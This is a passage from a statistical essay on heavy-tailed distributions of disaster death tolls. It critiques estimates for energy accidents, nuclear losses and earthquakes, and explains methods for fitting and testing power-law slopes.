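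The update also has to compare fuels whose accident lists have different minimum death counts. Coal, oil and gas have enough accidents with at least five deaths to list only those. Hydropower, wind and hydrogen have so few that their lists include every fatal accident. Spada and Burgherr correct for this by multiplying the death rate for each of these three by the share of accidents that killed at least five people, which is 45% for hydropower.

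This correction is too large, because severe accidents account for a bigger share of deaths than of accidents. The hydropower list has 16 accidents with 116 deaths. If seven were severe, the other nine killed at most four people each, or 36 in total. The severe ones therefore killed at least 80 people, compared with the 52 obtained by taking 45% of 116.

### The shape of the energy curves

Spada and colleagues compared six distributions for the death tolls in each of eight groups of accidents, rather than assuming a power law. They weighted each distribution by how well it fitted, with a penalty for extra parameters. The inverse Gaussian and the lognormal together received nearly all the weight in every group. The inverse Gaussian ranked first in seven groups, and the lognormal ranked first in the eighth, Chinese coal in 1994 to 1999, with 97% of the weight. The generalized Pareto, the standard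 model for the tail in extreme value theory, had a weight of 0.00 in every group.

An inverse Gaussian can look like a power law with an α of 0.5 over a range of sizes. Its density contains the same factor, x^(−3/2), but also an exponential factor that dominates at large sizes and quickly makes larger disasters almost impossible. Like the lognormal, it has a finite mean, so if either model is right even at the largest sizes, the exact cap hardly matters, provided it is well above the sizes where the curve has become steep.

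The zero weights are much weaker evidence about the tail than they appear to be. The researchers fitted each distribution to all accidents with at least five deaths. Most of those accidents are small, so a model's score depends mainly on how well it fits the small ones. The generalized Pareto is meant for accidents above a high threshold, and it could fit the largest ones well and still fit the whole list badly.

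The paper's averages also don't match its totals. For Chinese coal in 2000 to 2008, it gives a simple average of 55 deaths per accident, but its totals of 15,750 deaths and 1,214 accidents give 13. For coal in the OECD, it gives 39 where the totals give 26. The calculation may have used each different death toll only once, no matter how many accidents had that toll. This would also explain why the published measures of fit are far too small for a list of 1,214 accidents. If that is what happened, the weights are a poor guide to how often accidents of each size happen.

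The same doubt applies to a claim about mine closures. Spada and colleagues report that the expected toll of a Chinese coal accident rose from 41 to 57 deaths between the two periods, and suggest this is because large mines have more workers in danger at once. Their explanation is plausible, but the average toll calculated from the totals fell slightly.

For oil outside the OECD, where the record includes the *Doña Paz*, the fitted models give an expected toll of 124 deaths, compared with 173 for the simple average. The researchers describe their method as more resistant to outliers. That is useful when an extreme value might be a mistake, but the *Doña Paz* was a real accident, and on a flat curve, reducing the influence of such accidents also tends to lower the estimated risk.

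Zhou, Liu and Wang (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about shape in *Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency*. They found power laws with exponents of 1.55 for coal mining, 2.15 for transport, 2.16 for hazardous chemicals and 2.92 for construction. If these are density exponents, α is 0.55 for coal mining and above 1 for the other three. If they describe the F-N curve itself, α is above 1 for all four. Either way, coal mining has the flattest curve and construction the steepest.

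Differences like these cause problems when analysts combine industries into one list, because the sum of power laws with different slopes is not a power law. The combined curve gets flatter towards the right, where the industries with steep curves contribute little and the one with the flattest curve accounts for most of the accidents. A single slope fitted to the combined list would mostly describe the many small accidents and make the largest ones look too rare.

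### Delayed deaths

Coal and gas accidents mostly kill people at once. After a reactor accident, many of the deaths may come from cancers that appear decades later. No one can tell from any record which cancers the accident caused, so researchers have to estimate the number of these deaths from the radiation people received.

Analysts usually assume that the risk of delayed death from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small. A tiny extra risk for each of several million people then adds up to many deaths. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* cites calculations for individual plants in which the worst accidents cause about 100,000 delayed deaths, with a probability of one in 100 million or less per reactor-year. The paper attributes these high death tolls to the assumption of proportionality. Leaving out delayed deaths would move the right-hand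 end of the nuclear curve far to the left.

This makes energy sources difficult to compare. In Spada and Burgherr's results, new reactors have the lowest expected death rate of any technology, but reactors in general have the largest possible accidents. The nuclear figures come from a model and include delayed deaths, whereas the maximum for coal is the worst accident that has occurred so far, the 2014 Soma mine disaster in Turkey, which killed 301 people.

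### Nuclear losses in dollars

Too few serious reactor accidents have occurred to draw a curve of deaths from the record. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 years. Safety studies usually put the probability of damage to a reactor's core at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year, so even the higher value implies only about one such accident over that time. There had been three, or five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately, which raises the total by two-thirds.

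In *Exploring the limits*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger considered these numbers too small for firm conclusions and instead used a list of 99 incidents between 1952 and 2009. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled the list from archives, newspapers and press agencies. An incident qualified if it killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. Most were failures such as fires, leaks and corroded pumps.

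The costs of nuclear incidents, including damaged property and lost production, fit a power law with an α of 0.7 ± 0.1. With an α this low, the most expensive incidents account for most of the expected loss. The curve that engineers calculated for reactors falls off quickly above a billion dollars, but the recorded costs show no sign of a cutoff.

This α is for money and does not carry over to deaths. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor core but released little radioactivity, so it caused a very large financial loss and hardly any harm to health. If deaths were always proportional to cost, the two curves would have the same slope. If deaths grew only with the square root of cost, α for deaths would be 1.4, and smaller accidents would account for most of the expected deaths. The 99 incidents don't show which is closer to the truth.

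Sornette and his co-authors describe the list as a best effort that is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. Newspapers are likely to miss small incidents, which would make the lower part of the curve too flat. However, the estimates of α settle around 0.7 for losses above 30 million dollars, where omissions should be less common. The list also mixes different kinds of nuclear facility from around the world, while the calculated curve comes from studies of power reactors, so part of the gap between the two curves may be due to this difference in coverage.

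More surprisingly, the researchers found no significant difference in the distribution of losses between three periods with different incident rates. Incidents occurred at an average rate of 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl in 1986, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. The paper's text describes the last change as a fall of roughly 70%, but these rates imply about 40%. Because the rates are per year rather than per reactor, some of the early rise must reflect the growing number of reactors.

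They conclude that the industry became better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from getting worse. This resembles Evans's result for trains, where the accident rate fell but the average toll did not, and it has the same weakness. Even if all 25 incidents in a group follow the power law, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.14, so a moderate improvement in containing accidents could easily go unnoticed.

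### A model of cascading failures

To explain the difference between the calculated curve and the record, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* models an accident as a series of failing barriers. The model has only two main parameters.

An initial failure causes some damage. The accident then gets past each successive barrier with probability β until one holds. Each time it gets past a barrier, it causes additional damage equal to Λ times the damage at the previous step. The probability of getting past at least n barriers is β^n, and the damage at the nth step is proportional to Λ^n.

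What happens next depends on Λ. If it is below 1, each step adds less damage than the one before, so the total can never exceed a fixed maximum. If it equals 1, every step adds the same amount, and the losses follow an exponential distribution. If it is above 1, the damage grows at each step while the probability shrinks, and for large losses the result is a power law with

α = |ln β| / ln Λ

The reason is that multiplying the damage by Λ takes one more step, and one more step multiplies the probability by β.

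Fitting the model to the calculated curve gives β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which imply an α of about 2.2. Fitting it to the record gives β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10. These rounded values imply an α of 0.54 instead of 0.7, although 0.7 is within their margins of error.

The researchers emphasise that each parameter differs by only about 5%. But increasing β from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the probability that a barrier holds, from 10% to 5%, and an accident has to get past dozens of barriers to become very large. About one accident in 4,400 causes a total of 1,000 times the initial damage with the first pair of values, compared with about one in 11 with the second.

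No reactor has dozens of identical barriers in a row, and the researchers present the model only as a rough average of many possible paths. The slope of the curve cannot confirm the model, because many pairs of β and Λ give the same α. With β = 0.90, for example, a Λ of about 1.22 would produce the same slope as the values fitted to the record.

In the model, α is below 1 when β × Λ is greater than 1. This product is the expected damage at the next step as a multiple of the damage at the current one. It is 0.945 for the calculated curve and 1.045 for the record. If the record's Λ stayed at 1.10, β would have to fall from 0.95 to below 0.91 for moderate accidents to account for most of the expected loss. Preventing initial failures would lower the whole curve but would not change which accidents account for most of the expected loss.

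## Estimating the slope and testing it against other curves

The oldest way to find the slope of an F-N curve is to plot it on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, trace this method to Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century and Richardson's on wars in the early 20th. The slope estimated this way is often wrong, and its calculated margin of error is usually far too small.

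For the invented record of ten disasters, least squares gives an α of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.004, and the fitted line accounts for 99.9% of the variance. Such precision is implausible for ten events, and the real standard error is about 35 times as large.

The error formula assumes that the errors in the points are independent, but the points on an F-N curve are cumulative. The disaster that killed 600,000 people is counted in all ten, and one more disaster of that size would have raised every point to its left. The points therefore form a smooth row mostly because of how the curve is built.

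The few largest events also have great leverage because they lie far from the others on the horizontal axis. In the invented record, the largest disaster accounts for 48% of the squared horizontal spread used to calculate the slope. Leaving it out raises the least-squares α from 0.37 to 0.50. The original line also implies 10.3 disasters with at least 1,000 deaths, although the record contains only ten disasters in total.

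Clauset and colleagues tested line fitting on 10,000 simulated values from a power law with an α of 1.5. Least squares on the cumulative curve gave a close estimate of 1.487, but the stated error was only 0.0003, which put the true value more than 40 standard errors away. Fitting a line to a histogram was much worse, giving 0.39 or 0.19 depending on the bins. A high share of explained variance doesn't show that the data follow a power law, because a lognormal can also look almost straight over several orders of magnitude.

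### Maximum likelihood

The better method is to ask which α would make the recorded death tolls most probable. If the power law holds above a threshold N₀, the probability density of a death toll x is

(α / N₀) · (x / N₀)^−(α+1)

Multiplying the densities of all n events and taking the logarithm gives n·ln α − α·Σ ln(xᵢ/N₀), plus terms that don't affect which α is best. This is largest when

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/N₀)

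with a standard error of about α/√n. In other words, α is one divided by the average logarithm of the death tolls, measured from the threshold.

With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the ten logarithms run from 0.18 for the smallest disaster to 6.40 for the largest, and sum to 22.5. So α is 10/22.5, or 0.44, with a standard error of 0.14. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.76. If the power law is right, ten events are enough to show that this curve's slope is flatter than −1.

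Without the largest disaster, α is 9/16.1, or 0.56, and the mean recorded death toll falls from about 75,000 to about 17,000. The slope changes by less than its standard error because the largest disaster contributes only 28% of the sum of the logarithms, compared with 80% of the deaths. But when the slope is this flat, even a small change in it greatly affects the expected toll. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, the mean toll calculated from the fitted curve falls from 5.5 million to 1.4 million.

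On average, the estimate is too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), which matters for short records. With ten events, the excess is 11%, and correcting for it lowers the estimate from 0.44 to 0.40. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 events as a rule of thumb for a reliable estimate.

The other correction is needed when the threshold is only a few deaths, because death tolls are whole numbers and the formula assumes a continuous scale. Clauset and colleagues recommend subtracting half a death from the threshold, which makes the estimate accurate to about 1% for thresholds of six or more. For a list that starts at five deaths, like the one researchers use for energy accidents, the uncorrected formula would estimate an α of 1.0 as about 1.12. At a threshold of 1,000, the correction makes no difference.

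### Choosing the threshold

All of this assumes we know the threshold where the power law begins. If we set it too low, the estimate includes disasters that don't follow the law, and if we set it too high, too few events remain to estimate the slope well.

Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold by trying each death toll in the record. For each one, they estimate α from the events above it and measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of those events and the curve that the fitted power law predicts. They keep the threshold with the smallest distance. In their simulations, this worked well when about 1,000 or more events lay above the threshold, far more than most disaster records contain.

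Corral and Deluca (2012), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, see no reason why choosing the threshold with the smallest gap between the data and the fitted power law should work. Lowering the threshold adds events, which reduces the random part of the gap, and this reduction may outweigh the growing misfit. They cite simulations in which the method put the threshold well below the start of a true power law and then rejected the power law because the fit was poor.

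Their alternative is to run a goodness-of-fit test at every threshold and use the lowest one at which the power law passes with a p-value of at least 0.20, the cutoff they suggest. This keeps as many events as possible, but it extends the power law to smaller events only because the test finds little evidence against it. In a short record, almost any threshold might pass.

Statisticians have also criticised the Kolmogorov-Smirnov rule for the opposite fault, setting the threshold too high. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) found mathematically that the rule tends to do this and makes the slope estimate less accurate than it could be. Belzile and Davison (2026) cite this result in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, their review of more than 40 procedures. Both criticisms can be right, since the rule's behaviour depends on the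 shape of the distribution below the point where the power law begins.

The choice of procedure may affect whether a power law is rejected for real data. Clauset and colleagues rejected a pure power law for Californian earthquakes. In *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, Corral and González (2018) accepted one using an improved version of Corral and Deluca's method. The two studies used different data, so the method may not be the only reason their results differ.

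An older approach is to plot the estimate against the threshold. A Hill plot shows the estimated 1/α for the two largest events, the three largest and so on, and the analyst looks for a range where it is roughly constant. The plot is named after the statistician whose 1975 estimator is the maximum likelihood formula in another form. For the invented record, α stays between 0.42 and 0.44 as we go from the three largest disasters to the nine largest, each time using the next largest as the threshold.

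Real Hill plots are rarely so clear. Belzile and Davison call them "notoriously difficult" to read, because the line wanders like a random walk. Neighbouring estimates also share nearly all their data, so a flat stretch can arise by chance. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) recommends plotting against the logarithm of the number of events, which gives more space to the estimates based on the largest events. It also points out that the Hill estimate of 1/α is always positive. The true value for a lognormal is zero, but a Hill plot of lognormal data still gives a finite α.

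Analysts often treat the chosen threshold as if it were known in advance. Clauset and colleagues instead draw new datasets at random from the original events, repeat the whole procedure on each, and measure how much the threshold and α vary. For 211 American power cuts, this gave a threshold of 230,000 ± 90,000 customers, with 59 ± 35 events above it.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory offers a more flexible model for the events above a threshold. In the generalized Pareto distribution, the share of those events that kill at least N people is

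(1 + ξ(N − N₀)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is a scale in deaths and ξ is the tail index. When ξ is positive, the curve eventually becomes a straight line with α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero it is an exponential, and when ξ is negative there is a largest possible event. Belzile and Davison explain why the model is so widely used: for a broad range of distributions, the events above a high enough threshold approximately follow it.

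The pure power law is the special case in which σ equals ξN₀. For any other σ, the curve bends just above the threshold before it straightens, and fitting a straight line through the bend changes the estimated slope.

Suppose N₀ is 1,000 deaths, ξ is 1 and σ is 5,000. The slope is −0.2 at the threshold, −0.71 at 10,000 deaths and −0.96 at 100,000. A generalized Pareto fit to a long record from this curve would give an α of about 1. A pure power law fitted to the same events would give about 0.50, because most of them lie on the flat part near the threshold. It would overestimate the frequency of disasters with at least a million deaths by a factor of more than six. Raising the threshold to 100,000 would raise the pure power-law estimate to 0.98 but leave only about 5% of the events.

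Disaster records can easily show this kind of bend if small events are missing. So when the two models disagree, I would doubt the pure power law first, provided there are enough events to fit the other model.

The extra parameter makes the estimate less precise. According to Belzile and Davison, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for the generalized Pareto distribution and ξ/√n for the Hill estimate. When ξ is 1, the generalized Pareto distribution therefore needs four times as many events as the Hill estimate for the same precision. For the ten invented disasters, the generalized Pareto distribution gives a ξ of about 2.0 ± 0.9. The best estimate of α is about 0.5, but one standard error either way in ξ gives a range from 0.34 to 0.96.

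Belzile and Davison use 139 years of summer rainfall in Padua as an example. One automatic reading of the Hill plot gives a ξ of 0.29, or an α of 3.4. Two generalized Pareto tails, each joined to a separate model for ordinary rain, have a ξ of 0.08 and 0.16, or an α of about 12 and 6. These fits use different thresholds, which is part of the problem. The generalized Pareto fits give similar estimates of once-in-a-century rainfall at nearly every threshold, while the Hill-based estimate keeps growing as more of the data are included. Predictions can be steadier than the slope because σ and ξ can compensate for each other within the range of the record.

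### Testing the fit

Maximum likelihood returns a slope whatever the data look like. Corral and Deluca note that the data enter the formula only through their geometric mean. Ten disasters that each killed 9,483 people would have the same geometric mean as the invented record, and therefore the same α of 0.44, even though a straight line would not fit them.

To check the fit, Clauset and colleagues first measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the record and its fitted power law. They then simulate about 2,500 records from that power law, drawing the events below the threshold at random from the real ones. For each simulated record, they choose a new threshold, re-estimate α and measure the distance to the new fit. The p-value is the share of simulated records whose distance is larger than the real record's. They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

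Refitting the line to every simulated record is essential. A fitted line is closer to its data than the true line would be, so comparing the simulated records with the original line would make the fit to the real record look better than it is.

The invented record passes easily when we keep the threshold at 1,000. The largest gap between the record and the fitted power law is at 3,000 deaths, where the record has 70% of events and the power law has 61%. Nearly every simulated record of ten events would have a larger gap.

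Passing the goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence for a power law when the record has few events. Clauset and colleagues simulated data from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, each with 100 events above the same threshold, and all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. With fewer than about 100 events, the test typically did not reject a power law for any of them.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is also least sensitive at the ends of the curve. In a record of 100 disasters, the largest changes the cumulative share by only one percentage point, whether it killed a million people or a billion. As with the fits to energy accidents, the result depends mostly on the many smaller events.

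A likelihood-ratio test compares two fitted models. It divides the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other, takes the logarithm, and checks whether the result is further from zero than chance would explain.

On the invented record, the likelihood of the data is about 250,000 times higher under a power law than under an exponential, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.015) even with only ten events. A lognormal fitted above the same threshold has a likelihood 1.2 times that of the power law, which is too small a difference to favor either curve. Yet the power law predicts that one disaster in 167 will kill at least 100 million people, while the lognormal predicts about one in 1,700.

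With real data, too, the tests often can't show which curve fits better. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets, from word counts to solar flares, and found 17 consistent with a power law. The likelihood-ratio test ruled out a lognormal for only one of the 24, a data set that had already failed as a power law. For the power cuts, α was 1.3 ± 0.3 and the power law passed with a p-value of 0.62, but the likelihood-ratio test couldn't rule out a lognormal or even an exponential.

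### How many events are enough

The slopes 0.8 and 1.2 have very different consequences, since the largest events dominate the expected deaths only with the first. Suppose we know that one of these two slopes is correct, that the power law is exact and that the threshold is right. The best possible test would still make mistakes:

| Events above the threshold | Chance of picking the wrong slope |
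|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 16% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 67 | 5% |
| 100 | 2% |

At the invented record's rate of one disaster every five years, collecting 67 of them would take 335 years.

In practice, the analyst tests whether α is below 1, without two candidate slopes to choose between. If the true value is 0.8, the analyst needs about 120 events for an 80% chance of showing that α is below 1 at the usual 5% significance level. If it is 0.9, the analyst needs about 550. Flatter curves need fewer events, which is why ten were enough for an α of 0.44.

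Distinguishing a power law from a lognormal is harder. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) describes the most powerful unbiased test, which divides each event's size by the threshold, takes the logarithm, and compares the standard deviation of these logarithms with their mean. The two are equal for a power law, but the standard deviation is smaller for a lognormal because its curve bends downward, making very large events rarer. The ratio for the invented record is 0.89, but with only ten events, a power law often produces a ratio that low by chance.

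The number of events required for this test depends on how much of the lognormal lies above the threshold. If the upper half does, the ratio is 0.76, and about 75 events give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only the top 16% does, the ratio is 0.85 and the same chance requires more than 200 events. For the top 2%, it requires nearly 600. A wide lognormal can have a low median and still produce many huge disasters, so a threshold of thousands of deaths may lie far out in its tail, where the curve is almost straight.

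Confirming a power law takes far more data than rejecting one. In Virkar and Clauset's simulations of binned data, correctly choosing a lognormal over a power law took about 200 events. Correctly choosing a power law took about 20,000, which is more than any list of great disasters will contain. The difference arises because a sufficiently wide lognormal can closely imitate a power law, so when the power law is true, the best-fitting lognormal always fits nearly as well.

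Some tests often miss departures from a power law that are visible in a plot of the data. Taufer, Santi and colleagues (2018), in *A goodness of fit test for the Pareto distribution*, applied a new test to simulated samples of 1,000 values from a complete lognormal whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 3. The test rejected the power law only 12% of the time, though a histogram of the logarithms would have shown a bell shape. It uses each group's share of the total, and in such a wide distribution a few values make up most of the total. The test also assumes that α is above 1, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether a disaster curve is flatter than that.

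### Rounded and disputed death tolls

The formulas so far treat every death toll as exact, but historians often know only that an old disaster killed "tens of thousands", and official figures tend to be round numbers.

For tolls known only within a range, Virkar and Clauset adapt the whole procedure to counts of events in bins. Under a power law, the share of events between b₁ and b₂ is (b₁/N₀)^−α − (b₂/N₀)^−α, and the best α is the one that makes the observed counts most probable. If the bins are powers of ten, there is a short formula. Count how many tenfold steps each event lies above the lowest bin, take the average m, and

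α = log₁₀(1 + 1/m)

In the invented record, six disasters killed between 1,000 and 10,000 people, three killed between 10,000 and 100,000, and one killed more than 100,000. The disasters average 0.5 tenfold steps above the lowest range, so α is log₁₀ 3, or 0.48, with a standard error of 0.16. The exact tolls gave 0.44 ± 0.14. For a curve this flat, using only the order of magnitude of each toll loses almost no precision.

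The loss is greater for steep curves, because most of their events fall into a few bins. Virkar and Clauset calculate that when α is above 2, bins in powers of ten can require nearly eight times as many events as bins in powers of two. Binning also weakens the tests. When Virkar and Clauset sorted the Californian earthquakes into bins in powers of ten, the estimated α rose from 0.64 to 0.82, partly because the threshold moved, and the power law that Clauset and colleagues had rejected passed the test. Belzile and Davison warn that rounding also affects ordinary goodness-of-fit tests, since the standard tables for testing a generalized Pareto fit are valid only for unrounded data.

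Errors in disputed tolls may be much larger than rounding errors and may not be random. *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (2023) studies the Hill estimate for data in which every size is an approximation. Because the estimate uses logarithms, an error in a single toll has a limited effect. If the largest invented disaster had really killed 300,000 people instead of 600,000, α would be 0.46 instead of 0.44, while the mean toll would fall by 40%. An error shared by all the largest disasters is more serious. If chroniclers exaggerated larger tolls more, the fitted curve would be too flat, and a longer record with the same exaggeration wouldn't help.

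An analyst who drops the largest figures because they seem unreliable biases the slope. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) instead proposes a trimmed estimate that ignores the values of the largest events while correcting for their removal. In the invented record, this means treating the largest disaster as an event that killed at least 90,000 people, the toll of the second largest. The disaster then adds ln 90 to the sum but isn't counted in the numerator, so α is 9/20.6, or 0.44, compared with 0.56 when the disaster is deleted altogether. The slope depends much more on whether the disaster happened than on exactly how many people it killed.

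## Earthquakes and storms: how the size of the hazard relates to the death toll

The energy an earthquake releases and the number of people it kills both have heavy tails, but neither predicts the other well. Reuters' *Factbox-Latin America's 10 deadliest earthquakes* (2026) gives a death toll of 316,000 for the magnitude 7.0 earthquake that struck Haiti in January 2010. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck Chile the next month released about 500 times as much energy and killed 523 people, according to the Associated Press' *After Venezuela earthquakes, here are some of the deadliest in Latin America* (2026).

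The same mismatch can occur over a whole year. According to the seismologist Lori Dengler (2026) in *Not My Fault*, earthquakes released more energy in 2025 than in any of the previous 14 years, yet they killed far fewer people than average. The largest, off Kamchatka in Russia, did little damage. One of the two deadliest, in Afghanistan, had a magnitude of only 6.0.

### The Gutenberg-Richter law

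The energy side has the simpler curve. Seismologists describe it with the Gutenberg-Richter law,

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes per year with a magnitude of at least M, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, while the energy they release rises by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. On a graph of frequency against energy, α is therefore 1/1.5, or 0.67. Corral and González cite density exponents near 5/3 for many regions, which convert to the same value.

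A line this flat can't continue forever, because the mean energy would be infinite and the Earth contains a finite amount. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012) plots the average seismic moment, a quantity roughly proportional to energy, of shallow earthquakes worldwide since 1980, and the average never settles to a stable value. There is a physical limit because earthquakes release energy when rock slips along a fault, and faults have limited length and depth.

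That limit is hard to find in the data. Corral and González consider a straight line "not such a bad model" even for the largest earthquakes, though a line that becomes steeper than −1 near the end also fits. Pisarenko and Rodkin (2014), in *Statistical Analysis of Natural Disasters and Related Losses*, fitted the magnitudes of 324 earthquakes, all at least 6.8. Their best fit has a maximum magnitude, but they warn against relying on it because small changes in the recorded magnitudes can greatly change this estimate.

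### From energy to deaths

Most of the extra energy of a great earthquake goes into shaking a larger area, not into shaking each building harder. Pisarenko and Rodkin use a formula in which the peak acceleration of the ground near the epicentre is a little over half that of gravity, whatever the magnitude. The radius of this zone in kilometres is

10^(0.325(M − 5))

which is about 4.5 km for a magnitude of 7.0 and 17 km for 8.8. By this formula, the Chilean earthquake shook about 15 times as much ground this violently as the Haitian one, with 500 times the energy.

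If people lived evenly across the land in identical houses, deaths would be proportional to this area. One extra unit of magnitude would then multiply the deaths by 4.5 and divide the frequency by ten, giving an α of about 1.5. The formula understates the reach of the largest earthquakes, because their faults slip along hundreds of kilometres. But even if the area grew tenfold with each unit of magnitude, α would be 1. Worldwide estimates from actual death tolls are mostly between 0.5 and 0.75, so much of the flatness must come from where people live and the buildings they live in.

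Uneven population is one possible explanation for the flatness of the earthquake curve. Jo and Ko (2018), in *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster*, modelled disasters that cross a grid of unequally populated squares and kill a fixed share of the people in their path. Disaster sizes and square populations each have a tail, and unless both are very flat, the death tolls have the same slope as the flatter one. The populations of American cities have an α of about 1.37, so by this reasoning city sizes alone wouldn't make the earthquake curve flat enough.

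The share of people killed also varies widely. Nishenko and Barton (1995), in *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities*, a preliminary report for the US Geological Survey, describe a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in 1968 that destroyed every building in the Iranian village of Dasht-i Bayaz and killed 74% of the inhabitants. They blame mud walls, adobe brick and rubble masonry, which are common in Iran and Turkey. The United Nations disaster office, UNDRR, cites a projection of 1.69 earthquake deaths per 100,000 people in the Dominican Republic by 2030, which enforcing the building code could reduce to 1.40.

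The death toll of an earthquake also depends on the time of day. At night most people are indoors, which is most dangerous where houses collapse easily, while a daytime earthquake endangers people in schools and offices. The 1923 Tokyo earthquake struck just before noon, when many households were cooking over open flames, and killed 142,807 people. Pisarenko and Rodkin attribute this toll to fire.

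Two disasters in 2026 show how much these factors can matter at nearly the same magnitude. On June 24, a pair of earthquakes struck Venezuela, with magnitudes that De La Cruz (2026), in *Venezuela presents balance one month after the double earthquake*, gives as 7.2 and 7.5. The provisional toll was 5,069 by July 17, according to MercoPress' *Venezuela raises official death toll from June double earthquake above 5,000* (2026). Colombia's earthquake of August 10 had a magnitude of 7.4 in the Associated Press' *Magnitude 7.4 quake rocks western Colombia, killing at least 111 people* (2026), and Teraz.sk's *REKORDNÝ POČET OBETÍ* (2026) reported 329 deaths twelve days later. (A seismic catalogue counts the Venezuelan pair as two events, but a list of disasters would probably count it as one.)

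Wind speed has the same weakness when used to measure a storm's harm, because a violent storm over empty sea kills nobody. *TailWeather* (2026) compares its labels for extreme weather with EM-DAT, an international disaster database, but only as a plausibility check, because unusual weather and documented disasters need not coincide. Many storm victims drown. The 1970 cyclone in what is now Bangladesh killed up to 500,000 people, mostly by driving the sea over low-lying land, and some researchers list it as a flood.

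### Eight national curves

Nishenko and Barton asked whether death tolls follow a power law as regular as the Gutenberg-Richter law. For twentieth-century earthquakes in China, Japan, Italy, Iran, Peru, Turkey, Chile and India, they divided each death toll by the country's population at the time, which puts large and small countries on the same scale.

In six of the eight countries, the curve was nearly straight over three to five orders of magnitude, with slopes that give an α between 0.25 and 0.46. Where sources disagreed about a toll, Nishenko and Barton fitted the lowest and highest figures separately, and α hardly changed. The curves for Iran and Turkey broke off somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Nishenko and Barton think that construction there was so poor that earthquakes often reached the maximum possible toll.

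The main weakness is how Nishenko and Barton fitted the line. They used least squares on the cumulative curve, which makes the slope look more certain than it is. They also fitted only the "central linear segment", and a straight line will always fit well to a part of the curve chosen for being straight. This choice leaves out the right-hand end, where a bend would matter most.

A quick calculation shows the danger of extending these lines. Taking the lower death tolls, the line for China is

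N = 0.15 · f^−0.32

where N is the number of earthquakes in 90 years that killed at least a fraction f of the population. Setting f to 1 gives 0.15, so the line implies an earthquake that kills everyone in China once in 600 years.

The forecasts for smaller disasters were more plausible, and enough time has passed to check them. Nishenko and Barton estimated how often each country would have an earthquake that killed more than 10,000 people, from once in 11 years for Iran to once in 40 for Chile and India. Together, their rates imply about 12 such earthquakes between 1996 and 2025. There were six: in Turkey in 1999 and 2023, India in 2001, Iran in 2003, China in 2008 and Japan in 2011. If the rates were right, the chance of six or fewer was about 5%. The shortfall could be due to safer buildings, or to F-N curves that bend downward before they reach 10,000 deaths.

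The slopes also changed over time. Italy's α fell from about 0.4 in the nineteenth century to about 0.26 in the twentieth because fewer earthquakes killed small numbers of people, while the frequency of the worst ones stayed the same. In China, α fell from 0.42 to about 0.3 because more disasters had high death tolls.

### Worldwide death tolls

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, used maximum likelihood to fit power laws to EM-DAT's records of disasters from 1900 to 2013. Their exponent ν is that of the probability density, P(x) ~ x^−ν, so α is ν − 1.

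| Disasters | Fitted above | Published exponent | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 1,000 deaths | 1.51 ± 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Storms | 100 deaths | 1.65 ± 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Wildfires | 50 deaths | 1.51 ± 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 100 deaths | 1.81 ± 0.12 | 0.81 |
| All disasters | 5,000 deaths | 1.48 ± 0.03 | 0.48 |

Every α is below 1, so the largest disasters would dominate the expected deaths in each row. But the thresholds differ, so it is risky to conclude that earthquakes have a flatter curve than storms. The margin of error for wildfires is also too small. The whole wildfire list has 3,665 deaths, so at most 73 fires can have killed more than 50 people each, and the standard error should be at least 0.06.

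Chatterjee and Chakrabarti suggest that similar exponents for deaths and physical sizes point to similar mechanisms, but many mechanisms can produce similar exponents. They also give an exponent of about 2 for earthquake energy, or an α of 1, which conflicts with the α of 0.67 from the Gutenberg-Richter law. An α of 1 would fit the amplitude of the seismic waves, which grows tenfold with each unit of magnitude.

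Rodkin and Pisarenko (2008) found a steeper curve for earthquake deaths. In *Damage from natural disasters*, they estimated α at 0.71 ± 0.06 from the 150 deadliest earthquakes of the twentieth century, which caused 96% of that century's earthquake deaths. Their later book gives 0.73 ± 0.11.

The largest tolls give some reason to prefer these higher values to 0.51. *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (2017) uses a US Geological Survey list of 125 earthquakes that killed at least 1,000 people between 1900 and 2014. With an α of 0.51, we would expect four or five of them to have killed more than 650,000 people, the highest estimate for the 1976 Tangshan earthquake in China. None did, and the chance of that is below 1%. With an α of 0.71, we would expect about one, and the chance of none is 28%. Alternatively, 0.51 may be right for moderate disasters, with the curve becoming steeper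 at higher tolls.

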